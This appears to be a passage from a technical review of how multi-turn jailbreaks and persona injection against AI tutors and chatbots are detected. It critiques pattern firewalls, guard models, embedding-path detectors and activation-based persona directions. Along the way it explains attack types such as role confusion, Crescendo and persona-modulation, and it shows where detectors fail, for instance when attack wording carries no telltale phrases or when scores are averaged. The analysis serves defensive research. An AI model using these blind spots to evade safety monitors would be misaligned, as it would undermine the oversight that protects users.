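| Persistent attack | 0.5 four times | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmless chat with one odd phrase | 0.5 once, 0 three times | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
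| Long harmless chat | 0.05 forty times | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 |

Averaging the scores dilutes the one bad message in the first attack, so that attack scores barely higher than the chat with an odd phrase. Adding the scores up gives longer conversations higher totals, so forty harmless messages score as high as the persistent attack. Using the highest score makes the first attack easy to detect but doesn't distinguish the persistent attack from the chat with an odd phrase.

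An average also can't exceed the highest score in the conversation. With a threshold of 0.7, an attack that scores 0.5 on every message would not trigger an alarm, however long it lasted. Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks, and five stayed below the threshold even though every user message matched a pattern.

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested averaging in a related detector, which represents each message by a list of numbers instead of a single score. When they replaced the detector's learned weighting of messages with a plain average, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Their attacks include a persona-adoption group, but the example they give is a user who poses as a journalist, which does not change the target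 model's persona.

Two other designs repair the sum. *SafeDream*, an early-warning detector from 2026, subtracts what a harmless turn would normally add. *SafeDream* (2026) converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, Λ, and updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + Λ − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If harmless turns typically score 0.05, κ is about −2.9, and forty such turns leave the total at zero. A turn that scores 0.3 has log-odds of about −0.8, so each one adds 2.1.

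The second repair gives older turns less weight. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) multiplies the previous total by 0.85 before adding the new turn's score, and raises an alarm if one turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6. Two consecutive turns that score 4 give a total of 7.4 and trigger the alarm. If ten neutral turns follow a single turn that scores 4, the total drops to 0.8. HRGuard is meant to detect users who want help manipulating another person, and it is slower than a pattern detector because a language model scores each turn.

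### The "Peak + Accumulation" formula

Corll's formula, published in March 2026, starts with the highest message score and adds to it for persistence and variety. It scans only user and tool messages, matching them against patterns in four categories. A fifth category detects repeated requests by comparing messages.

| Category | Weight | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Role confusion | 0.5 | Telling the model that it is in a new or unrestricted mode |
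| Instruction seeding | 0.4 | Asking the model to remember something for a later message |
| Deferred authority | 0.3 | Claiming that an administrator has given permission |
| Escalation probing | 0.3 | Asking the model to try to bypass a rule, or to pretend |
| Repetition | 0.2 | Sending nearly the same message again |

Role confusion is the closest category to persona injection, but it covers only personas that the attacker announces. Deferred authority concerns the speaker's claimed role instead. The score of a message is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The conversation score is:

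score = peak + ρ × match ratio + δ × extra categories + βₑ + βᵣ

The result can't exceed 1, and the firewall blocks the request if it reaches 0.7. The terms are:

- **peak**, the highest message score in the conversation;
- **match ratio**, the share of scanned messages that match at least one pattern;
- **ρ**, the weight given to persistence, 0.45 by default;
- **extra categories**, the number of different categories matched after the first;
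- **δ**, the amount added for each extra category, 0.15 by default;
- **βₑ**, an escalation bonus of 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three turns in a row, and otherwise 0;
- **βᵣ**, a repetition bonus of 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are nearly the same, and otherwise 0.

To compare two messages, the program divides the number of three-word sequences they share by the number of distinct three-word sequences across the two messages combined. A result above 0.5 counts as a repeat. The program skips messages shorter than 20 tokens, because short replies such as "thanks" often recur.

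Suppose an attacker sends the mathematics tutor two ordinary questions about fractions. In the third message, the attacker announces a new mode in which the tutor mocks its students. This message matches role confusion. The peak is now 0.5 and one message in three has matched, so the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.65, just under the threshold. In the fourth message, the attacker claims that the school has approved the change. This message matches deferred authority, so the score rises to 0.5 + 0.45 × 2/4 + 0.15 = 0.875 and the firewall blocks the request.

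Suppose a child also asks two ordinary questions, then tells the tutor that it is now a pirate, in wording that matches role confusion. The score is again 0.65. The child's fourth message is another question about fractions, which lowers the score to 0.5 + 0.45 × 1/4 = 0.6125, and the lesson continues.

However, the harmless result depends on when the child made the pirate request. The formula applies from the second user message onward. If the child had opened with the request, one of the first two messages would have matched, giving a score of 0.725, and the firewall would have blocked an ordinary question about fractions. Role confusion alone triggers a block once it appears in at least 44% of the messages.

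### What the test measured

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It flagged 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of the harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%.

Nine of the attacks were handwritten. Corll built the other 579 from WildJailbreak, a collection of single-turn prompts, by extracting 5,529 sentences that fit four of the detector's categories and combining them into conversations. In 179 conversations, all the sentences came from one category, and in 300 they came from several. The remaining 100 opened with harmless turns and then escalated. No attacker conducted these conversations, and the detector was built to find this kind of attack wording. The 90.8% result is therefore better evidence that the formula combines matches well than that it would catch the same share of real attacks.

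The formula missed 54 attacks. In 39 of them, the attack wording came only from deferred authority or escalation probing. When the peak is 0.3, the score reaches 0.7 only if at least 89% of the messages match. The other 15 began with harmless turns, which lowered the match ratio. That ratio is an average, so the formula keeps some of the weakness it was meant to remove.

The choice of ρ also depended heavily on how the attacks were built. When Corll raised it from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because all the conversations in which every message scored 0.3 now reached the threshold. Real attacks probably include fewer such conversations. Corll reports choosing the settings on separate data, but gives the same numbers of attack and harmless conversations for the tuning run as for the final test, so it is unclear whether the two datasets were separate.

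Corll gives no separate recall for role confusion. The formula caught all nine handwritten attacks. At least two of them used role confusion, and one of those combined it with a persona. None of the 39 misses from the weaker categories involved role confusion, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks relied on it. The test also didn't check whether a model's persona changed, because the detector doesn't scan the replies.

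Recall was 0% on two further collections, one of Crescendo-style attacks and one of social engineering. Corll left them out of the main results on the grounds that pattern matching can't detect such attacks. It might also miss persona attacks that never announce the persona.

### False alarms from legitimate role-play

All 121 false alarms came from the real chats in WildChat. Corll traces them to role-play in which the user tells the model it is now in character, to discussions of what AI can do, and to fiction with authority figures, but doesn't report how many fell into each group. Another 60 harmless conversations, each with one suspicious message among three or four ordinary ones, caused no false alarms. That result was almost certain, because the formula gives a single match in four messages a score of at most 0.6125 unless the message fits more than one category.

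Corll blames the false alarms on the patterns and thinks better ones would fix them. That may be true for discussions about AI, but it is doubtful for role-play, because a game and an attack can open with the same sentence. They differ in whether the deployer allows the new persona and in what the user does with it. A user who tells a tutor who it is now may want it to talk like a pirate, which is harmless, or like a bully, which is not. In 2023, Shen and colleagues likewise found that most of the jailbreaks they collected resembled ordinary requests for role-play and games.

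Trained detectors have related problems. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a safety model for young people's chats that sometimes classified fictional dialogue as a real threat. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier flags messages that open like a jailbreak even if the actual request is harmless. That is a false alarm for a content filter but may be correct for a persona detector, since an order to discard the deployer's instructions can be an attack whatever request follows. Labels made for harmful content may therefore mark some persona injections as safe and some messages without one as unsafe.

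The 1.20% would probably be higher on a service where role-play is the main activity. Corll's harmless conversations came from general ChatGPT use and excluded any with a turn marked as toxic, which may have removed darker fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of character chatbots, found a clear demand for intimate role-play and warned that heavy restrictions might drive users to less regulated platforms. A detector that treats every new character as an attack would block this role-play.

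Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, show how badly a threshold can transfer to real users. Their detector measures how a message would change the target model's weights in training rather than matching patterns, but it also scores only the user's messages. They set a threshold on 183 artificial chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, where it flagged 8.7% of the chats. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, which included role-play.

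### What the error rates mean when attacks are rare

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. The true rate for persona injection is unknown. With Corll's error rates, a million conversations would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 908 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Harmless conversations | about 12,000 | about 987,000 | 999,000 |

About 7% of the alarms would be real (908 of roughly 12,900). If the firewall blocked every flagged conversation, it would block about thirteen harmless users for each attacker. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall.

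Corll reports that 81.5% of the alarms in the test were real and concludes that the patterns are specific enough for production use. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations, 55 times the share assumed here. If only 7% of alarms are real, an alarm might still be a useful reason to run a slower check, but it is weak grounds for ending a conversation.

### Attacks without telltale wording

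A better rule for combining scores doesn't help if the patterns match nothing. The July revision of *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) added a test of a pattern detector on 8,276 attacks from three collections that were not used to design it. The detector caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions. For attacks worded like ordinary task requests, Munirathinam describes a detection ceiling of 35% to 45%.

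That ceiling is approximate, since detection rates within this group ranged from 11.7% to 75.4% depending on the collection and the type of attack. The tests also used single texts rather than persona conversations, and many of those texts were instructions planted in documents or tool results. Still, the result is a reason to expect poor detection of personas that build up by implication. The student who gradually draws the tutor into mockery never tells it to ignore anything, and the PHISH attack never names the persona it creates.

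A smaller test in the same paper included a group of attacks called role hijacking. Munirathinam hid reworded attacks in 30 business documents and scanned them with the patterns and two other text-based detectors, but no trained classifier. Together they caught 22 of the 30, including every role-hijacking attack. The rates for the five groups imply about six attacks in each, so this is encouraging but very thin evidence, and it again concerns single texts. One of the added detectors compares messages with known attacks and allows for synonyms. Elsewhere in the paper, it caught 19 of 20 familiar attacks, but none after Munirathinam reworded them while consulting the detector's word list.

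### Trained guard models on conversations

A guard model is a language model trained to label messages or whole conversations as safe or unsafe. On harmless single prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. If one flagged message counts as an alarm and errors are independent, Prompt Guard's rate rises to about 11% over twenty harmless messages.

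Turn-by-turn filtering also misses harm that develops gradually. Tan and colleagues wrote 1,000 five-turn conversations in which users either sought help manipulating someone or sought protection from it. Without a filter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave harmful help in 46.9% of the conversations. Llama Guard lowered that to 29.6%, Qwen3Guard to 43.4% and ShieldGemma to 45.2%. HRGuard, with its fading total, lowered it to 3.3%, but the comparison favors HRGuard. Its designers built it for this kind of harm and specified which users were seeking protection, so it could skip their conversations. The users in these attacks did not try to change the model's persona.

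A guard model's performance can depend as much on which messages it receives as on how it combines scores. Sheta and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages, three at a time, and used the highest score. Its AUROC for separating 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from real chats was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. On 149 successful Crescendo attacks, the AUROC was 0.15, so the attackers' messages usually looked safer than ordinary ones. Sheta and colleagues withheld the replies, where the harmful content appeared, so they don't consider this a general weakness of Llama Guard. A persona detector that scans only user messages has the same limitation, because if a model playing a tutor becomes contemptuous, the contempt appears in its replies.

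Guard models can do much better when they see the full transcript. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports AUROCs close to 1 for both Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard on artificial conversations. On 750 human-written attacks that escalated gradually and 222 harmless chats, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997, but Llama Guard fell to 0.695.

Mishra and colleagues also created 200 persona-priming attacks, in which the conversation stays inside a fictional character's frame, and 200 harmless conversations on matching topics. Together these are nearly a suitable test of persona detection, but the overall AUROCs don't isolate this group, and the human-written attacks used escalation instead of a new persona. It is still unknown how often a guard model mistakes sincere multi-turn role-play for an attack.

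## Detecting attacks from the shape of the conversation

Text detectors fail when no message contains suspicious wording. But an attacker who steers a conversation step by step might still leave a pattern in how the content changes from one message to the next, and some researchers have tried to detect attacks from that pattern.

### From messages to a path

An encoder is a program that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Similar texts get similar numbers, so their points are close together. Encoding every message in a conversation gives a sequence of points, or a path.

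Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the measurements. Suppose the first message lies at (0, 0) and the second at (3, 0), so the first step has length 3. The table shows three possible positions for the third message, each 4 units from the second. Directness is the straight-line distance from the first message divided by the path length.

| Third message | Path length | Bend at the second message | Distance from the start | Directness |
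|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0) | 7 | 0° | 7 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 90° | 5 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0) | 7 | 180° | 1 | 0.14 |

These measurements describe the shape of a path but not its direction. Rotating the whole path would not change them, so a tutor that drifts toward pirate talk and one that drifts toward contempt could have identical values.

The shape of an ordinary conversation carries some information about its quality. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) trained a model to pick the better of two dialogues from their shape alone, and it was right 68.20% of the time. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70.04% of the time. Combining the two raised this to 80.17%, so shape seems to hold information that the language model missed.

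### What PsychoPass predicts

In *PsychoPass* (June 2026), Ozmen and Majumdar applied the same idea to attacks. They used PyRIT to run 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open models, with goals from three collections of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B played the attacker for up to eight turns. Another model scored each reply, and an attack stopped and counted as a success as soon as a score exceeded 0.8. Overall, 69.6% of the attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

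The data contain only attacks, so PsychoPass learns to separate successful attacks from failed ones, rather than attacks from harmless conversations as a detector must. A deployer would usually want an alarm for a failed attack too, but in this experiment such an alarm counts as an error.

PsychoPass describes each path with two kinds of features. Seven are based on distances:

- the path length;
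- the distance between the first and last messages;
- directness;
- the average step length;
- the variation in step length;
- the distance from the start divided by the number of messages;
- circularity, which measures how much the points vary in their distance from the center of the path.

The other features track each of the 100 most variable dimensions over time. One of them, "stretch-decreasing", is the longest run of messages in which a dimension's value never rises. Another, "outlier timing", records whether unusually high or low values come early or late. PsychoPass summarizes these features across dimensions, so the summaries don't show which dimensions changed.

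Ozmen and Majumdar calculated the features for the whole conversation, the user's messages and the model's replies. They then trained two standard classifiers, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

### Most of the signal was length

In the first test, PsychoPass reached an AUROC of 0.991, but this was mostly an artifact of the experiment. Every failed attack lasted eight turns, the limit, while successful ones lasted 3.3 on average, so a rule that predicted success for any attack shorter than eight turns would have been almost perfect. Removing the turn count from the features made no difference because the classifiers then relied on path length, which grows with every message.

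This signal can't be used during a live conversation, because the conversation's final length isn't known yet. At turn three, an attack that will succeed at turn five is the same length as one that will fail at turn eight.

In other datasets, attacks run longer than harmless conversations. A detector that learned only this difference would flag long harmless conversations and miss short attacks. The detector in *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) may have this problem. It feeds embeddings of the user's messages into a recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each turn. On 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, its recall was 83% and its false-positive rate works out at about 3.5%. But the median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation four. The researchers, who work for a company that develops the detector, report no results for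 conversations of equal length. Sheta and colleagues reduced this problem in their test by choosing real chats with a similar spread of turn counts to their human-written attacks.

To remove the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long. This left 2,926 attacks, of which 21.9% had succeeded. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and classifier.

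They estimated how much length had contributed by converting each AUROC into a separation, d′, which is the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a d′ of 3.35, and 0.700 to a d′ of 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared separations add up to the total:

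3.35² = (length)² + 0.74²

Length therefore has a separation of about 3.27 and accounts for 95.1% of the squared total.

The calculation assumes that the features are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Turn counts violate this assumption because every failed attack had the same number of turns. The two AUROCs also come from different samples, as the six-turn sample includes nearly all the failed attacks but only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful ones. The 95.1% is therefore a rough description of these data, but the drop in AUROC leaves little doubt that conversation length accounted for most of the first result.

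### Accuracy after two to six turns

Ozmen and Majumdar then removed the last turns one at a time to see how early the remaining signal appears. They compared PsychoPass with one guard model, Llama Guard 4. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Recall is the share of eventually successful attacks that each method flagged.

| Turns seen | PsychoPass AUROC | Llama Guard 4 AUROC | PsychoPass recall | Llama Guard 4 recall |
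|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 | 72% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 | 64% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 | 60% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 | 59% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 | 59% | 4% |

Each row comes from a single run with about 585 test conversations, so the AUROCs have a margin of error of roughly 0.06. PsychoPass is probably better than chance even after two turns, but the differences between neighboring rows could be noise.

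The first row is not purely a prediction, because if an attack succeeded on turn six, the six-turn path already includes the harmful reply. The other rows avoid this problem, but all five leave out attacks that succeeded before turn six. Those were the large majority of successes and most needed an early warning. The results also don't include a measure like the one in *SafeDream*, which counts how many turns the alarm comes before the model complies.

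PsychoPass has an advantage in the comparison with Llama Guard 4 because it was trained on this same kind of attack. Llama Guard 4 screens for harmful requests and other harmful content, which failed attacks can also contain. The two recall columns were also measured at very different false-positive rates.

### The false-positive rate

Ozmen and Majumdar don't state the false-positive rate at the threshold they used, but their other figures imply 40% in the best six-turn configuration and between 42% and 46% in the other three configurations. In the best one, averaged over ten runs, recall was 68.2%, and 32.3% of the alarms were for attacks that succeeded. Out of 1,000 attacks, 219 would succeed and PsychoPass would flag about 149 of them. It would raise about 462 alarms in total, so about 313 of the 781 failed attacks would also be flagged.

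No deployer could use a threshold that flagged 40% of harmless conversations. The paper plots recall against the false-positive rate for all thresholds but gives exact figures for only one. Under its normal-distribution model, with a d′ of 0.74, recall would be roughly 29% at a false-positive rate of 10% and 6% at a rate of 1%. The model also predicts 69% recall at a false-positive rate of 40%, close to the measured 68%, but it may fit less well at stricter thresholds.

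The same model allows a fairer comparison with Llama Guard 4, which flagged about 9% of the failed attacks after six turns. If PsychoPass flagged the same share, its recall would be about 27%, hardly better than Llama Guard 4's 24%. After two turns, its advantage would be larger, but its recall would still be only about 12%, compared with about 4% for Llama Guard 4.

All these rates describe failed attacks. The false-positive rate on harmless conversations is unknown and could be higher or lower.

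### The detection bound

The paper also derives an upper limit on the error rate of a classifier that uses a single feature after k turns:

error ≤ exp(−Δ² / 8σ²)

Δ is the gap between the feature's average values for successful and failed attacks, and σ describes the feature's spread. The bound assumes that extreme values are no more likely than in a normal distribution with that spread, and that the spread doesn't depend on k. It also assumes that the gap never falls below a fixed minimum after a warm-up period.

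The gap would have to be about 4.3σ for the bound to guarantee an error of at most 10%. The measured gap was only 0.74σ, even with all the features combined. At that size, the bound guarantees only that the error is below 93%, which is a weaker guarantee than guessing provides. (The paper's formula for the minimum number of turns contains log ε, where ε is the permitted error, but it should contain log(1/ε).)

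Ozmen and Majumdar say the bound explains why a few turns are enough. But the bound assumes the gap appears after the warm-up period and doesn't predict when that will be. The evidence for an early signal comes entirely from the experiment.

### Two encoders with similar scores

Ozmen and Majumdar tested two encoders. TF-IDF counts the words in a message and gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, while qwen3-embedding-8b is a language model trained to represent meaning. With six turns, TF-IDF had AUROCs of 0.700 and 0.680 for the two classifiers, compared with 0.672 and 0.653 for qwen3-embedding-8b. The difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so an encoder that takes little compute, such as TF-IDF, might be enough.

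The researchers conclude that attacks leave a geometric fingerprint that doesn't depend on the encoder. But stretch-decreasing and outlier timing were the most important features with the word-count encoder, while path length was the most important with the language model. No group of features was reliably important in all four combinations of encoder and classifier, so the similar scores may come from different signals.

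Some of the signal may also be specific to this experiment. The researchers ran two attacks per goal and don't report keeping each pair together in either the training or the test data, so a test conversation could closely resemble a training one. They also don't report testing on a target model absent from the training data.

### Harmless conversations also drift

Steady drift away from a conversation's starting point is not evidence of an attacker. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for up to 20 turns. The replies started in a similar region of the embedding space, then moved toward a separate region for each model. The same happened when the models had no side to defend. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations between people and a language model, also found continuous drift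 from the start in one of its conditions.

If paths differ between models, as Ko and Geiping's result suggests, PsychoPass's classifiers might partly identify which target model is replying and use that model's typical success rate.

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence about harmless conversations because they tested 8,182 of them, including some written to resemble attacks. Replacing their detector's learned weighting of turns with a plain average cut recall sharply but lowered AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.960. An average discards the order of the turns, so most of the information was in their content. A version that compared the turns without referring back to individual words had a false-positive rate of 5.1%, compared with 2.8% for the full detector. These results suggest that the path works better when added to the text than when used in place of it.

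### What a changed persona would look like

PsychoPass has not been tested on persona injection. All the attacks in its data used Crescendo, which needs no change of persona. The data also contained no harmless role-play, so there is no evidence about whether an agreed change of character would trace a path similar to that of an attack.

A detector that looks for large movements could flag legitimate role-play, which already causes false alarms for text detectors, and miss a gradual attack. If a child asks a mathematics tutor to talk like a pirate, the tutor's vocabulary changes abruptly and its replies probably move a long way. If a student gradually draws the tutor into contempt, most of its words may still be about fractions, so its replies might move less.

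Embeddings can track a persona more directly if the questions stay the same. *SPASM* (2026), a method for generating simulated dialogues, uses the same questions to test a model's persona before a conversation and at later turns. It measures drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the earlier and later answers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so identical answers give a drift of zero.

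Repeating the questions removes much of the effect of a changing topic. A deployer could ask them in a copy of the conversation, without interrupting the user's chat. But the answers are self-descriptions, which can change more than behavior does, as they did in the PHISH experiments. The drift score also wouldn't distinguish an attack from a game that the deployer allows.

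## Reading persona changes from a model's internal activations

Detectors that work on text or embeddings can detect a persona change only once it shows in the wording. A model computes its activations before it produces each word, so they might reveal a change earlier, or reveal one that doesn't show in the wording. Ye and colleagues used activations to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Other researchers have used them to measure which persona the model is answering in.

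### Finding a direction by subtraction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token, usually several thousand numbers long. Like an embedding, this list is a point in space, but it comes from the target model rather than a separate encoder.

Some properties of the text correspond to a direction in the model's activation space. To find the direction for contempt, a researcher could ask a model the same questions twice, once with a system prompt for a contemptuous tutor and once with one for a patient tutor, then average the activations over each set of replies and subtract the patient average from the contemptuous one. Both sets answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common.

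Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and their averages were (1, −1) over the patient replies and (4, 3) over the contemptuous ones. Subtracting the first average from the second gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of any point (x, y) onto this direction is 0.6x + 0.8y, which measures how far the point lies along it. The table uses a threshold of 2.3, halfway between the projections of the two averages.

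| Reply | Average activations | Projection | Above 2.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient reply | (1, −1) | −0.2 | No |
| Slightly dry reply | (2, 1) | 2.0 | No |
| Joke at the student's expense | (3, 2) | 3.4 | Yes |
| Typical contemptuous reply | (4, 3) | 4.8 | Yes |
| Patient reply in pirate talk | (5, −4) | −0.2 | No |

The pirate reply is 5 units from the typical patient reply, as far away as the typical contemptuous reply, but at right angles to the contempt direction. Its projection onto that direction is therefore the same as the typical patient reply's. This measurement would also miss any harmful persona at right angles to the contempt direction.

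In practice, a deployer would choose the threshold by its false-positive rate on harmless conversations.

### "Persona Vectors": one direction per trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated this subtraction, so a tester only has to describe a trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) adapts the method and describes its steps. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions and instructions for a judge. To find the direction, the target model answers twenty of the questions ten times under each prompt, which gives up to 1,000 replies for each side of the trait. The judge removes replies that don't match their prompt, and the direction is the difference between the two sides' average activations over the remaining replies. The other twenty questions are used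 to test the direction.

A model may refuse to act out an unpleasant trait. Without the judge's filter, those refusals would count as examples of the trait and make the direction less accurate.

Later work has reused directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy, apathy and impoliteness. The impoliteness direction comes closest to the contemptuous tutor. But each direction is named only for the trait the model was prompted to show. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which uses seven of these directions, warns that they are not independent psychological assessments.

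A detector can read the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, or average it over the reply. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does both. The early reading is more useful for prevention, because a service could withhold a contemptuous reply before a student saw any of it. But it can only show the model's tendency, and the reply might turn out differently.

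*Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts that set a trait at five levels of strength, and the scores rose roughly in line with those levels. This shows that the directions can register degrees of a trait. It is weaker evidence about the model's later behavior, because the study compared the scores with what the prompts requested, not with what the model did.

All these directions were found using personas that a system prompt openly assigns, but an attacker may instead build a persona from examples in the conversation. There is some evidence that the two methods produce similar activations. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared personas set by a system prompt with personas set by a few examples, and their activations had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.92 at the layers most relevant to safety. A direction found with system prompts may therefore also detect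 a persona built from many examples in the conversation history, as in the PHISH attack, though the comparison didn't include PHISH.

The Big Five traits that PHISH reverses also correspond to directions in a model's activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derived these directions from questionnaire items and found that they also separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, most clearly in the middle to late layers. Adjectives and questionnaire items both describe personality explicitly, but a detector for an AI tutor would have to find the same trait in text that doesn't mention personality, such as an explanation of fractions.

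### "The Assistant Axis": distance from the default persona

A trait detector needs a list of traits to watch, and an attacker might choose one that isn't on it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, whatever the new persona is.

The researchers studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and oracle, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, producing 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 in total. A judge removed replies that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

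The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with consultants, reviewers and analysts at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The model's default persona was close to the consultants' end, but nowhere near either end of the other main directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the fully played roles. They recommend this subtraction for other models, where the main direction might measure something else.

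To check that the axis affects behavior, they added or subtracted it while the models were writing, a technique called steering. When steered away from the default, the models more readily claimed to be human or gave themselves invented names. With strong steering, Llama's and Gemma's writing became mystical and theatrical. Steering toward the default reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks, usually because the models redirected to a harmless answer rather than refusing.

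#### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The target models had no system prompt, and nobody was trying to attack them. They stayed near their default persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned them about AI consciousness. This happened in all three target models, whichever of the three other models played the user.

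The most recent user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position, although each message also reflects the conversation so far.

If this holds for attacks, an injected persona may not last unless the attacker keeps reinforcing it. One of the paper's case studies fits this. A first message told Qwen to be a broker who deals in inside information, and its position dropped far from the default. Questions about the broker's background kept it there, while ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back. Qwen had answered every earlier harmful request, but after the how-to questions it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

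The persona stability seen in coding conversations may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding-agent sessions and found substantial persona drift in some models and little in others. It judged the models' replies rather than their activations, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

#### How position related to harmful replies

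Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether distance from the default predicts harmful replies. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. For each of the 2,750 possible first turns, they compared the position of the first reply with the share of second replies that were harmful.

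The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the default end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, but many roles far from the default were also harmless. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, yet the demon gave more harmful replies.

This result is useful for persona injection because the reading came before the harmful request. The main weakness of the axis as a detector is that it can show that a model has left its default persona but not whether the new persona is dangerous or even unwanted. In Qwen, "pirate" was among the five roles least similar to the default, so a child's harmless request for pirate talk would probably produce a large shift. In Llama, "tutor" was near the default end and "sarcastic" and "petty" were among the least similar traits, so a tutor that became contemptuous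 would probably register as well. A single threshold on the axis would have trouble blocking the contemptuous tutor while allowing the harmless pirate.

A deployer may also want a persona far from the default, such as a pirate. If an attacker made the model drop that persona, its activations would move toward the "safe" end of the axis, which would not trigger an alert.

#### Limiting the activations

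Lu and colleagues also used the axis for a defense, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum projection, τ, and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If v has length 1, the minimum is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along the axis. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes. The best results came from a minimum close to the default persona's average, applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

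The test used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from the persona-modulation attack by Shah and colleagues. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%. A success rate of 80%, for example, would fall to just over 32%, which means many attacks would still succeed.

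Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised scores slightly. But Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the best setting using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks for which they report results, so a fresh test might show a smaller benefit or some loss of ability.

None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model keeps an assigned persona. Capping pulls the model toward the developer's default persona, which might make a deployed pirate or game character dull. With capping on, Qwen still accepted the role in the broker conversation but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is encouraging, but it comes from one conversation.

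The jailbreaks in the main test put the persona in the system prompt, so the 60% figure doesn't cover personas that an attacker builds up over several turns. The researchers replayed a few longer conversations with capping and found that it prevented the harmful replies. None of the models was a frontier model or used reasoning.

### "Representation Transitions": movement between turns

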